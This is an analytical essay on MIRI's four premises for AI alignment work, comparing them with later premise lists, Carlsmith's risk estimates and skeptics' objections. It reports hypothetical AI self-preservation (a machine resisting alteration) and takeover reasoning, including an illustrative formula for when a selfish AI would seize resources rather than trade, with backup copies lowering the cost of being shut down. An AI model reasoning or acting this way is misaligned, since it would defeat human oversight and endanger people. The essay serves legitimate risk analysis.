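# MIRI's "Four Background Claims": Nate Soares's premises for AI alignment work

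## The 2015 post and the structure of its argument

Nate Soares published the short essay *Four Background Claims* on 24 July 2015, soon after becoming executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It sets out the premises behind MIRI's mission of making sure that smarter-than-human AI does good once somebody creates it. An AI is smarter than human if it is clearly better than any human at solving problems. The extreme case is usually called "superintelligence".

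In *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (2015), Soares described MIRI as a research nonprofit working on the technical obstacles to designing beneficial AI of this kind. MIRI (2015) counted three current researchers, with two more due to start that summer. In *Introductions* (2015), Soares recalled attending his first MIRI workshop in December 2013 while working at Google, then spending a little over a year as a research fellow and writing a dozen papers, half of them as primary author. In *June 2015 Newsletter* (2015), Muehlhauser, the previous director, announced the handover to Soares for 1 June.

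MIRI wrote the essay as part of a series for its summer fundraiser, which raised $631,957 from 263 donors. Four earlier posts covered the fundraiser's format, the institute's recent successes, its spending plans and the case for giving early. This was the first to argue for the mission itself. Soares was writing for potential donors, who needed a reason to think the problem deserved money but did not need a forecast.

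The four claims, close to his wording, are these:

1. Humans have a very general ability to solve problems and reach goals in many different domains.
2. AI systems could become much more intelligent than humans.
3. If we create highly intelligent AI systems, their decisions will shape the future.
4. Highly intelligent AI systems won't be beneficial by default.

Soares follows each claim with an opposing view, a short response, a note on why the claim matters and one item of further reading. The second claim has three opposing views: that brains do something no computer can copy, that the algorithms of intelligence are so complex that nobody will be able to program them for centuries, and that humans are already near the physical limit of intelligence. The other claims have one each. The only opponent he names is the economist Robin Hanson, to whom he attributes versions of the view that there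 is no general intelligence to acquire. Most responses are no longer than a few paragraphs, so the essay works better as an outline of the argument than as a full defence of it.

### How the claims fit together

The four claims are of different logical kinds. The first is a factual claim that humans have general intelligence, meaning the ability to solve problems and achieve goals across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. Soares offers no formal definition and remarks that anyone who had one would be better placed to program general intelligence. He uses the claim to suggest that general AI can be built. He reasons that if evolution produced some key part of this ability in the few million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged, engineers might need only a fairly short list of insights to produce it too.

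The second claim is about what *could* happen. The third is a conditional and doesn't address whether anyone will build highly intelligent AI systems. The fourth is about what happens by default, if developers only make AI more capable and do no further technical work on its goals. It is compatible with a very good future if somebody does that work.

Together, the four claims make roughly this argument. People can probably build general problem-solvers, and these systems could far surpass their builders. If they do, the systems' decisions will determine much of what happens afterwards, and those decisions will not serve people well without extra technical work. So whether anyone does that work may matter enormously.

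The case for donating needs two more premises, which Soares supplies outside the numbered list. The first is that somebody will build superintelligence. In his closing paragraph, he calls this almost certain within a century or two, barring catastrophe. The second is that useful research is possible now, which he leaves to the next post in the series, *MIRI's Approach*.

Soares summarizes the four claims as the core of an argument that AI "is important". He adds that billions of dollars are going into making AI more capable and comparatively little into making it safe. The word "extinction" does not appear in the essay. Soares ends by writing that superintelligent systems will have either an extremely positive or an extremely negative impact. This goes further than his argument, because the four claims don't rule out a middling result.

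The post leaves three assumptions in the background. The largest is that advanced AI will be an agent with goals. When Soares answers the hope that smarter machines will also be kinder, he describes a system that predicts the results of its possible actions, ranks them and carries out whatever leads to the highest-ranked outcome. He doesn't include a numbered claim that highly intelligent AI must work this way, and a system could fit the first two claims without doing so. The other two assumptions concern time. Soares thinks human-equivalent AI is likely within a century but reports that MIRI's researchers tend to lack strong beliefs about the date. He also includes no premise about how fast AI will improve, though he suggests that a machine better than people at science could quickly gain the upper hand.

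### Earlier and later lists

MIRI has stated its basic premises several times, and comparing the versions shows which of these gaps it later filled. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, wrote *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* in 2013. Soares (2017) gave "four key propositions" in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google. MIRI published *The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, in 2025.

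| List | Premises | What the writers conclude |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2013 | Intelligence explosion; orthogonality; convergent instrumental goals; complexity of value; fragility of value | Start basic research early; a careful project needs an edge over careless ones |
| MIRI, 2015 | Humans have general intelligence; AI could far exceed it; such AI would shape the future; it won't be beneficial by default | AI is important, and safety research gets comparatively little effort |
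| Soares, 2017 | Orthogonality; convergent instrumental strategies; large and rapid capability gains; alignment looks difficult | The field should make solutions a priority |
| MIRI, 2025 | No ceiling at human level; superintelligence will very likely be goal-oriented; it will very likely have the wrong goals; building it with wrong goals would be lethal; aggressive policy can avert catastrophe | Halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide |

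Some of these terms recur throughout the debate. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. *Convergent instrumental goals* are subgoals that help with most final goals, such as acquiring resources or staying in operation. Yudkowsky expects an *intelligence explosion* when an AI uses its gains to improve its own algorithms or get more computing power. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The *complexity thesis* is that describing human values takes a great deal of information, and the *fragility thesis* is that a goal system that gets 90% of those values right may deliver far less than 90% of what people care about.

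Unlike the other lists, the 2015 list does not include orthogonality or convergent goals among its numbered claims, though Soares used both in the body of the essay, where an imagined cancer-curing machine resists alteration because alteration would slow it down. Omitting them kept the list to four statements a newcomer could take in at once, but "won't be beneficial" does not explain why a powerful AI would be harmful rather than merely useless. The 2017 propositions supply that explanation: AI systems won't naturally share human objectives, systems with different objectives tend to end up competing with people for resources, rapid capability gains would give them the advantage, and the problem is hard to fix. Even so, Soares told the audience that the propositions "don't mean that we're screwed".

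A milder strengthening appears on a page where MIRI later condensed the 2015 series. The third claim there is that smarter-than-human AI would likely have a "dominant advantage" over humans, which is much stronger than the claim that it would shape the future.

By 2025 MIRI had made goal-directed behaviour a separate premise. It argues that finishing long tasks in a world full of obstacles requires a disposition to keep steering towards a target, so AI that is good at such tasks will have that disposition. MIRI is also no longer vague about dates, and would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon, and MIRI wants an effective worldwide ban on such AI until people know how to align it. In 2013 Yudkowsky had seen the main task as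 doing research rather than stopping bad actors.

The stronger conclusion therefore rests on premises that the 2015 list did not contain, and readers who accept the older list can still object to the newer one. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter under *The Problem* objected that it relies on very fast improvement in AI, and would have been less critical if it had concluded only that AI poses very large risks and that survival is uncertain.

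### Putting numbers on the premises

Soares attached no probabilities to the four claims. The best-known attempt to do this for an argument of the same family is by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve. For the period up to 2070 he gives these estimates, each on the supposition that all the earlier premises are true:

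1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Versions that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power like this, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
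6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically cuts the value humanity's future could have: 95%.

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. With low and high guesses for the premises the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%. In November 2025, on leaving for the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), put the probability that the technology such companies are building destroys humanity's future in double digits, this time without the 2070 deadline.

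Multiplying is legitimate here only because the figures are conditional. The rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and it extends to any number of steps. The error would be to take each premise's probability as it looks from today and multiply those, as if the premises were separate coin tosses. They probably share causes. If alignment is very hard, for example, flawed systems are more likely to reach the market, and people are also more likely to fail at correcting them afterwards. Suppose six premises each look 50% likely from today. As independent events they come to 1 in 64, under 2%. If the truth of the first lifts each later one to 90%, they come to about 30%.

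In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares says he thinks Carlsmith should have raised the later probabilities much more. He calls the problem the multi-stage fallacy, in which someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain at each of *n* steps will end up with a total near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Soares's own probabilities for a three-step version of the argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, while those for the six-step version multiplied to about 69%. He took the gap as a sign that he, too, had underrated the later steps. Carlsmith replied that some arguments do require several separate things to go wrong, and that how hard alignment is seems to have little to do with how soon AI arrives. He conceded that he was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise. His report also treats the total as a lower bound, because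 a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false.

These six premises are more detailed than the 2015 list. Carlsmith's first adds a deadline to Soares's "could" and specifies that the system is an agent. His second gives a reason to expect that someone will build it. His fourth and fifth separate very expensive damage from total loss of control, which Soares's phrase "shape the future" combines. But whether the risk is 5% or 77% makes little difference to the conclusion Soares drew in 2015. Carlsmith called even a 5% risk "disturbingly substantive", and a risk of that size is reason enough to fund alignment research, though it would not support a forecast of extinction.

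### Vague words and missing scenarios

A skeptic can also object to the wording. "Intelligence" covers prediction, planning, persuasion and many other abilities, and a machine may be far better than people at one and worse at another. The post also gives no measure of "beneficial".

The first of these complaints barely weakens the modest conclusion. Soares only needs AI to outperform people at the kinds of work that change the world, especially science and engineering. A machine that could not forecast the weather three months ahead would still matter a great deal if it could invent better than any laboratory. Someone predicting extinction must also explain which abilities would let AI defeat people who control its hardware and are watching for trouble.

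The complaint about "beneficial" is sound even against the modest version of the fourth claim. Many people found GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, both clever and useful. Its developers had worked on its behaviour as well as its abilities, so it is not a clean test of whether AI is beneficial by default. But without a stated measure of benefit, a reader cannot tell what evidence would count against the claim.

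A skeptic can also object that Soares gives no detailed scenario. He imagines a stamp-collecting AI that ends up converting all the matter it can into stamps, but he doesn't explain how it gets from buying stamps to commanding nanomachines while people look on. Long plans can fail at many points, so it is fair to ask for the steps. Nobody needs to know them to show that the problem deserves research, just as Carlsmith didn't need to know them to estimate the risk at 5%, but their absence is a serious objection to an estimate like 90%. MIRI answers that nobody can predict in detail what a superintelligence would do, that many different routes end in catastrophe, and that an AI could try several at once and need only one to work. This answer assumes that the AI is far more capable than its opponents and has goals that conflict with theirs, which the skeptic has not yet granted.

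## Claims 1 and 2: general intelligence and AI that exceeds it

The first claim in "Four Background Claims" is about human general intelligence. Soares bases it on the observation that humans readily master fields their distant ancestors never encountered, such as calculus and flying aircraft, using the brains they inherited from those ancestors. He grants that this ability probably consists of several cognitive faculties and their interactions, but his point is that together they make humans much more versatile than chimpanzees.

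Soares also infers from the same comparison that a fairly short list of insights might be enough to build general AI. A reader can accept the first claim without this inference, because human versatility could come from an enormous number of useful parts, each of which engineers would have to reproduce. Robin Hanson thinks something like this.

### Hanson's many tools

Hanson's disagreement is narrower than Soares describes. He finds it plausible that machines will eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, but he doubts there is a central ingredient whose discovery would get them there quickly. For the same reason, he doubts that a single project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world.

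On his account, "intelligence" is a name for doing well on average across many mental tasks. A brain does well because it has many useful modules, none of them fully general, and uses many of them for each task. This would also explain why some people are better than others at almost everything. If most tasks draw on many modules, people's scores on different tasks will tend to correlate even when the modules vary independently. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that there is a single underlying faculty.

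Hanson's main evidence comes from outside brain science. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he points out that in industry, schooling and business, most of the value lies in specific tools and little of it in the most general ones. Innovation follows a similar pattern. The biggest jumps account for a small fraction of the total improvement in the best locomotives since about 1800. Citations are distributed across papers in much the same way in every academic field, even mathematics, where one might expect a few deep results to dominate. Unless intelligence is an exception, building it should take very many small advances. Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away.

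He also compares the brain to a computer program of 100,000 lines that spends 90% of its time on just 100 of them. In a brain, where everything runs in parallel, those 100 lines would fill 90% of the volume. A researcher who worked them out would understand most of the tissue but still couldn't build a working brain, because the other lines handle rare but important situations. He gave insects as an example, arguing that computers passed the cockroach in processing power long ago, but nobody could yet build a machine that did everything a cockroach does.

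This is a reasonable default, but a survey of tools can't show whether there is a general method for making them, because most tools would be specific either way. A learning algorithm is such a method. Hanson recognized this possibility when he told AI Impacts that the outlook would be quite different if existing kinds of machine learning could do nearly everything once they were big enough, though he said he did not believe they could. He also named evidence that would change his mind, such as a new architecture that made a system 10 or 100 times better instead of 10% better.

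On chimpanzees, Hanson defers to research on cultural evolution. He says that an individual human who grew up without culture would not be much cleverer than a chimpanzee. In his account, humans pulled ahead because they became slightly better at watching others, imitating them, controlling their hands and making distinct sounds, which was enough for discoveries to accumulate across generations. If Hanson is right, Soares's comparison is weaker evidence than Soares wanted, because the ability that evolved quickly was mostly a talent for copying. Hanson's argument gives little reason to expect slow progress in AI, though, since a machine can start from the culture that people have already written down.

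### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public over whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people's sense of their own generality is an illusion. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* gives his example of chess, which he says people are terrible at because they lack the memory to search through many possible lines of play.

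Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he regards the brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, idealized computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. In principle, they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Soares gave this same evidence for claim 1 ten years earlier.

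LeCun and three co-authors gave a fuller answer in February 2026, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that humans are general in either sense, because people can neither act intelligently in every computable environment nor adapt to every computable task. Even if the brain were roughly a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious, its limited memory, time and attention would confine it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, and that writing a program that plays much better is not particularly hard. On their view, people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

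The paper also draws on David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "No Free Lunch" theorem, which establishes that no single learning method works best for every problem. Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy, arguing that a system that spreads a finite supply over infinitely many tasks has, in the limit, nothing left for any of them. They advise developers to build specialists and combine them where necessary, with separate AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry, for example.

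All of this is evidence against universal intelligence, which Soares never claimed. He compared humans with chimpanzees, which cannot learn even the rules of chess, the game in which computers beat Carlsen. The theorem covers every possible problem, including endless ones without any pattern, while the problems people care about come from one physical world and share a good deal of structure. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves credit humans with an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize" within the range of tasks they evolved to address. That range has to be wide enough to include number theory and aircraft design, which is all the generality claim 1 requires.

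The chess example even helps Soares's second claim. If the best human player is weak by the standard of an ordinary computer, evolution did not take people to the limit of what is possible. Goldfeder and colleagues agree, and they want the field to aim for AI that can learn to beat humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do at all. They call such AI "potentially realizable" and would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They do differ from Soares in favouring many coordinated specialists over one all-purpose system. This difference bears more on whether AI could take control than on whether it could surpass people.

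### Three reasons to doubt that AI could surpass people

Soares answers three objections to claim 2. The first is that brains do something no computer can copy. He replies that brains are physical systems, and that computers can in principle reproduce the input and output of any physical system if certain versions of the Church–Turing thesis hold. The original thesis is that a Turing machine can do any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. Soares needs a stronger, unproven version, in which computers can simulate any physical process. Even if that version is true, how long the simulation would take would still be unknown.

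His other reply is better because it does not depend on simulating anything. If people have something that computers lack, such as conscious experience, it matters here only if its absence stops engineers from building machines that solve problems. Goldfeder and colleagues set consciousness aside for the similar reason that it offers no test of engineering progress.

The second objection is that the algorithms are too complicated for anyone to program for centuries. Soares responds with an argument from evolution. The genus *Homo* split from its relatives only 2.8 million years ago, and humans developed their cognitive advantages in that time. He concludes that whatever separates humans from less intelligent species cannot be extremely complicated, and that chimpanzees must already have had the building blocks. Since dolphins are fairly intelligent too, he thinks the building blocks probably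 go back to the mouse-sized ancestor they share with humans. The objection would then require mouse-level intelligence to take centuries to program, which Soares found hard to believe given the pace of AI research.

At 25 years per generation, 2.8 million years is about 112,000 generations. This limits how much new machinery natural selection could have produced, but it does not show that the difference is easy to engineer. Small changes can have large effects because of what they act on. A mechanic, for example, can make a car much faster by adjusting the engine without knowing how to build one. Nervous systems had also been evolving for hundreds of millions of years before that mouse-sized ancestor appeared, so tracing the building blocks back to it places the hard part earlier but does not make it any smaller. The argument then depends mostly on its last step, the speed of progress in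 AI. Hanson rejected that step as well. In his view, computers had long since passed the processing power of a mouse by 2019 but could not remotely do what mice do.

The evolutionary evidence better supports a different conclusion, that people can create intelligence without deciphering its algorithms, provided that a good enough search can find them. Natural selection produced human intelligence by trial and error, without any understanding of it. In 2015 Soares wrote of comprehending intelligence and programming it into machines. By 2025 MIRI was describing modern AI systems as "grown", and quoted the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who likened designing a learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. Hinton said that the resulting networks are good at doing things, but that people don't really understand how they do them. The objectors may well have been right that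 the algorithms are indecipherable, but they were wrong to think that this would delay AI for centuries.

The third objection is that humans are already close to the physical peak of intelligence. Soares thinks this would be as surprising as a law that aeroplanes could not outfly birds. MIRI's 2025 text gives more detail. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The birth canal held back the growth of the human brain, because it can only widen so far before it interferes with walking upright, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. And AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and within three days played far better than any human, without using any human games.

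The transistor figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A large neural network needs a vast number of switching operations to produce one sentence, so faster parts do not make a machine think faster by the same factor. Go is more convincing because machines overtook people at it and spent almost no time at the level of the best professionals.

### What a thousand-fold speed-up is worth

Soares's own argument that intelligence does not peak with humans is mainly about speed. He thinks physics would allow a computer to simulate a human brain at thousands of times its normal speed. Some people object that this would hardly matter, because researchers have to wait for data from physical experiments. Soares finds it hard to believe that a team running 1,000 times faster would fail to outperform its normal-speed counterparts. He argues that many experiments can also be sped up, and that such a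 team could quickly develop better tools.

A simple formula helps to judge this. It is an illustration and does not appear in the post. Let *s* be the share of research time that nobody can shorten, such as waiting for cells to grow, and suppose that everything else goes 1,000 times faster. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/1000).

| Share that nobody can shorten | Overall speed-up | Time needed for ten years of research |
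|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 2-fold | 5 years |
| 10% | about 10-fold | 1 year |
| 1% | about 91-fold | 40 days |
| 0.1% | about 500-fold | 1 week |

The people who worry about experiments are right that waiting for results removes most of the gain from faster thinking. With *s* at 10%, even infinitely fast thinkers could speed up research at most 10-fold. But Soares said only that the fast team would outperform the others, and a team that does ten years' work in one year does. Speed would be nearly worthless only if almost all research time were spent waiting.

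The share is close to zero in mathematics and very high in a trial of a drug's long-term effects. It could fall, because a fast team would have time to plan each experiment more carefully and might replace some with simulations. But the problems left at the end would tend to be those that require the most waiting. The formula also leaves out Soares's further expectation that machines could reason better at the same speed. Better reasoners might need fewer experiments to reach the same answer.

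### The record up to late 2026

Developers achieved general ability in machines by a route that neither Soares nor Hanson had described. They trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, in the best-known case by having the network repeatedly predict the next piece of a text, rather than programming a short list of insights or writing thousands of modules by hand. The recipe is short, as Soares hoped, but the resulting networks are huge and may be closer to Hanson's picture. Goldfeder and colleagues point to models that route each query to specialized parts of the network as evidence that breadth comes from internal specialization. Hanson mistakenly expected that people would have to find all those parts themselves, and his estimate of a century or more now looks far too long.

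Mathematics gives the clearest evidence on claim 2, because computers can check the answers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines long, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

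Nobody can yet read the Riemann proof in the ordinary way. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for humans passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". But a person helped find the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Anthropic reports that in an earlier attempt Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but produced a lesser result as a by-product, which two of the company's mathematicians then examined.

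The length of the proof also bears on LeCun's argument, repeated by Goldfeder and colleagues, that language models are brittle on long tasks because they produce their output piece by piece and their errors compound. If each step has an independent chance *e* of going wrong, the chance that *n* steps all go right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At one error per million lines, a proof of 17 million lines would be correct about once in 24 million attempts. The calculation assumes that nothing catches the errors, but Lean does catch them, so a model can try again. Few fields have a checker like that, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence about work such as diplomacy or business strategy, where mistakes may take years to show.

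AI research itself lies somewhere in between, and people still matter a great deal there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found that AI was automating some components of AI research and development but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end, and that humans remained involved. A month later, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu sounded more impressed. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

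Both statements can be true. By the formula above, a lab that did half of its work 1,000 times faster and the other half at the old human pace would only double its speed, and smaller savings would barely change the total. The October finding deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it comes from a formal assessment of exactly this question. It does not count against claim 2, which is about what AI could become, but it does mean that by late 2026 AI could outdo people at some of the hardest kinds of thinking without yet being able to run a whole research programme in their place.

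## Claim 3: whether highly intelligent AI would shape the future

Soares connects intelligence to control by comparing AI with people, since an ability such as proving theorems does not by itself give a machine control over anything. People use their intelligence to invent plans and technology, and so change their surroundings. More intelligent systems should be able to do more of this, and could end up with significantly more control over the future than humans have.

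Soares calls this the most uncertain of his four claims, although his answer is still a clear yes. He is unsure whether an AI could gain a *decisive advantage*, meaning a technological or strategic lead large enough for its holder to prevail over everyone else. The claim's wording, "Their decisions will shape the future", is broader. It could mean only that AI decisions will matter greatly, as the decisions of governments and central banks do now, and that could be true even if no AI ever gets such a lead.

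The comparison with people better supports the weak reading. Billions of people gained control of the environment over thousands of years, and no single person ever held it. By analogy, a large population of AI systems could come to run much of the world, but it doesn't follow that one of them could defeat humanity and all the other systems.

### Trading and taking

Soares responds to the view that no AI, however intelligent, could out-compete humanity as a whole, so machines would have to work with people and join the economy. He accepts that AI would start out this way, and that even his stamp-collecting AI would probably begin by earning money to buy stamps. But once it had nanomachines, it would not necessarily care whether the matter it converted came from dirt, money or people. He argues that a selfish agent takes part in the economy only while trade gains it more, on balance, than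 taking what it wants.

Numbers make this condition easier to examine. The post contains none, so the following ones are only an illustration. Suppose that trade is worth *T* to the AI. Seizure is worth *R* if it succeeds, which happens with probability *p*, and costs the AI *L* if it fails, perhaps because people shut it down. On average, seizure pays when

*pR* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *T*, which is the same as *p* > (*T* + *L*)/(*R* + *L*).

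With *T* = 10, *R* = 1,000 and *L* = 500, the threshold is 510/1,500, or 34%. An AI would keep buying stamps if it estimated its chance of success at 30%, and would attack if it estimated 40%.

| Change to the example | Chance of success above which seizure pays |
|---|---|
| No change | 34% |
| Trade is worth twice as much (*T* = 20) | 35% |
| Failure costs ten times as much (*L* = 5,000) | 84% |
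| Failure costs nothing (*L* = 0) | 1% |
| The prize is 100 times larger (*R* = 100,000) | 0.5% |

Making trade more profitable barely helps when an AI could gain this much by force. People's safety depends mostly on how likely the AI is to fail and how much it would lose if it did. A more capable AI would fail less often, and one with backup copies elsewhere would lose less if somebody shut down one copy.

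The illustration omits several factors. Rival AIs might defend the people they work for, which would lower *p*, or join the attack, which would raise it. Laws increase *L* only if someone can still enforce them against the AI. Trade worth 10 a year for 50 years comes to 500, which raises the threshold to 67%, although the AI could also spend those years waiting for better odds. The formula also describes a selfish agent. An AI whose goals ruled out theft would not steal even if it were certain to succeed. The need for deterrence therefore depends on whether developers can give AI such goals, which is a question for claim 4.

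### Hanson on rivals and deterrence

Robin Hanson thinks competition and law would keep most AIs trading. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he expects many organizations to supply many AIs, each with similarly able competitors. Suppliers and customers would suffer most of the harm from any misbehaviour, which gives them a reason to test and monitor their systems.

Hanson accepts that a coalition of AIs and their allies might seize human property, and that most humans might then die. But any coalition with a temporary majority of force could do the same, and working adults do not kill retirees for their savings. He thinks this is mainly because people fear punishment and disapproval, rather than because they are kind. They also have reason to fear that one seizure would make the next easier, and that they would be its victims. In the formula, punishment raises *L* and the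 prospect of being next lowers *R*.

Deterrence requires someone strong enough to punish the offender, and nobody could punish an AI with a decisive advantage. Hanson therefore also has to argue that no AI will get so far ahead. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he rejects, in which a small team's AI makes one improvement after another and within days to months becomes more powerful than the rest of the world economy. Hanson likens this to the plot of a supervillain comic and lists fifteen reasons for doubt. Some overlap with his case that intelligence consists of many separate tools. Another is that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in 60 years of research. By 2023 he put the probability of a similar scenario at much less than 1%. The scenario requires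 three things at once, each of which he argued is rare: a very large advance, an advance that improves abilities across the board, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for long.

That figure is too low for the strong reading. The conditions tend to occur together, since an advance that improves nearly all of an AI's abilities is likely to be a large one. Hanson's scenario also includes an AI whose goals change radically without its owners noticing, which Soares's claim doesn't depend on. In Soares's version, the machine may gain its advantage "for itself or for its operators", and the operators might be a company or an army acting openly.

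Soares also gives reasons why a modest lead might grow. Software can copy itself onto any hardware it can get, whereas a human expert takes decades to raise and train. Faster research could also extend a lead. If one laboratory worked at ten times the usual pace while the others did not speed up, it would make two and a half years of progress in three months. Google's October 2026 report found nothing like this. Soares adds that people coordinate more slowly and less well than distributed software could. Copies that all want the same outcome have little to negotiate, although they would compete if each wanted something for itself, such as stamps for its own album.

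All this makes it likely that advanced AI would outpace unaided people. It is weaker evidence that one AI would outpace other AIs, which can also work fast and make copies. The history Soares cites doesn't help much either. Technologically superior groups have often dominated their rivals, but few relied on those rivals for essentials, as an AI would at first rely on people for electricity. A decisive advantage is therefore plausible for a project that pulls far ahead of everyone else, but much less plausible for one AI among many equals, unless the others cooperate with it.

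### Intelligence, power and slow diffusion

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to arguing from intelligence at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they contend that power is what matters, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. They believe people can keep control of even very advanced AI, and that doing so will become a growing share of human work.

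They also expect to have time to arrange this. After someone invents an AI method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to change their habits, and organizations and laws have to adapt. Electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factories gained much only after their owners redesigned them around production lines. Collecting experience can also be slow. The game-playing program AlphaZero trained against itself in hours, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because their mistakes could kill people. Although 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

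Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project forecasters behind the scenario "AI 2027", replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor find such figures misleading because much of doctors' AI use is mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. In a 2024 survey, only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

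The argument about doctors matters less than the AI Futures Project's other point, that its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. The US military did not wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. But it bought from four competitors, which is the kind of market Hanson expects.

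Narayanan and Kapoor are right to separate intelligence from power, because an AI needs hardware, money or human help before it can act on its plans. This weakens the strong reading, in which the AI has to acquire all of these against resistance. It has little effect on the weak reading, because slow diffusion would delay AI's influence without making it small. Electricity, which Narayanan and Kapoor put in the same class as AI, spread slowly and still transformed the twentieth century.

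### Handing over control step by step

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated attempt by AIs to gain power.

They begin by asking why economies and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living and the customer has earned money too. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

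If AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, workers will no longer receive most of the income, and they will lose influence as consumers as well as workers. A company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that doesn't. A state that depends on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the next harder to resist, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that money to influence politics and public opinion.

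Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

This route supports the weak reading of claim 3, because AI decisions come to matter enormously without any AI gaining a decisive advantage. It also poses a problem for MIRI's plan. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because every system could do as its owner wished while competition pushed the owners towards a result few of them wanted.

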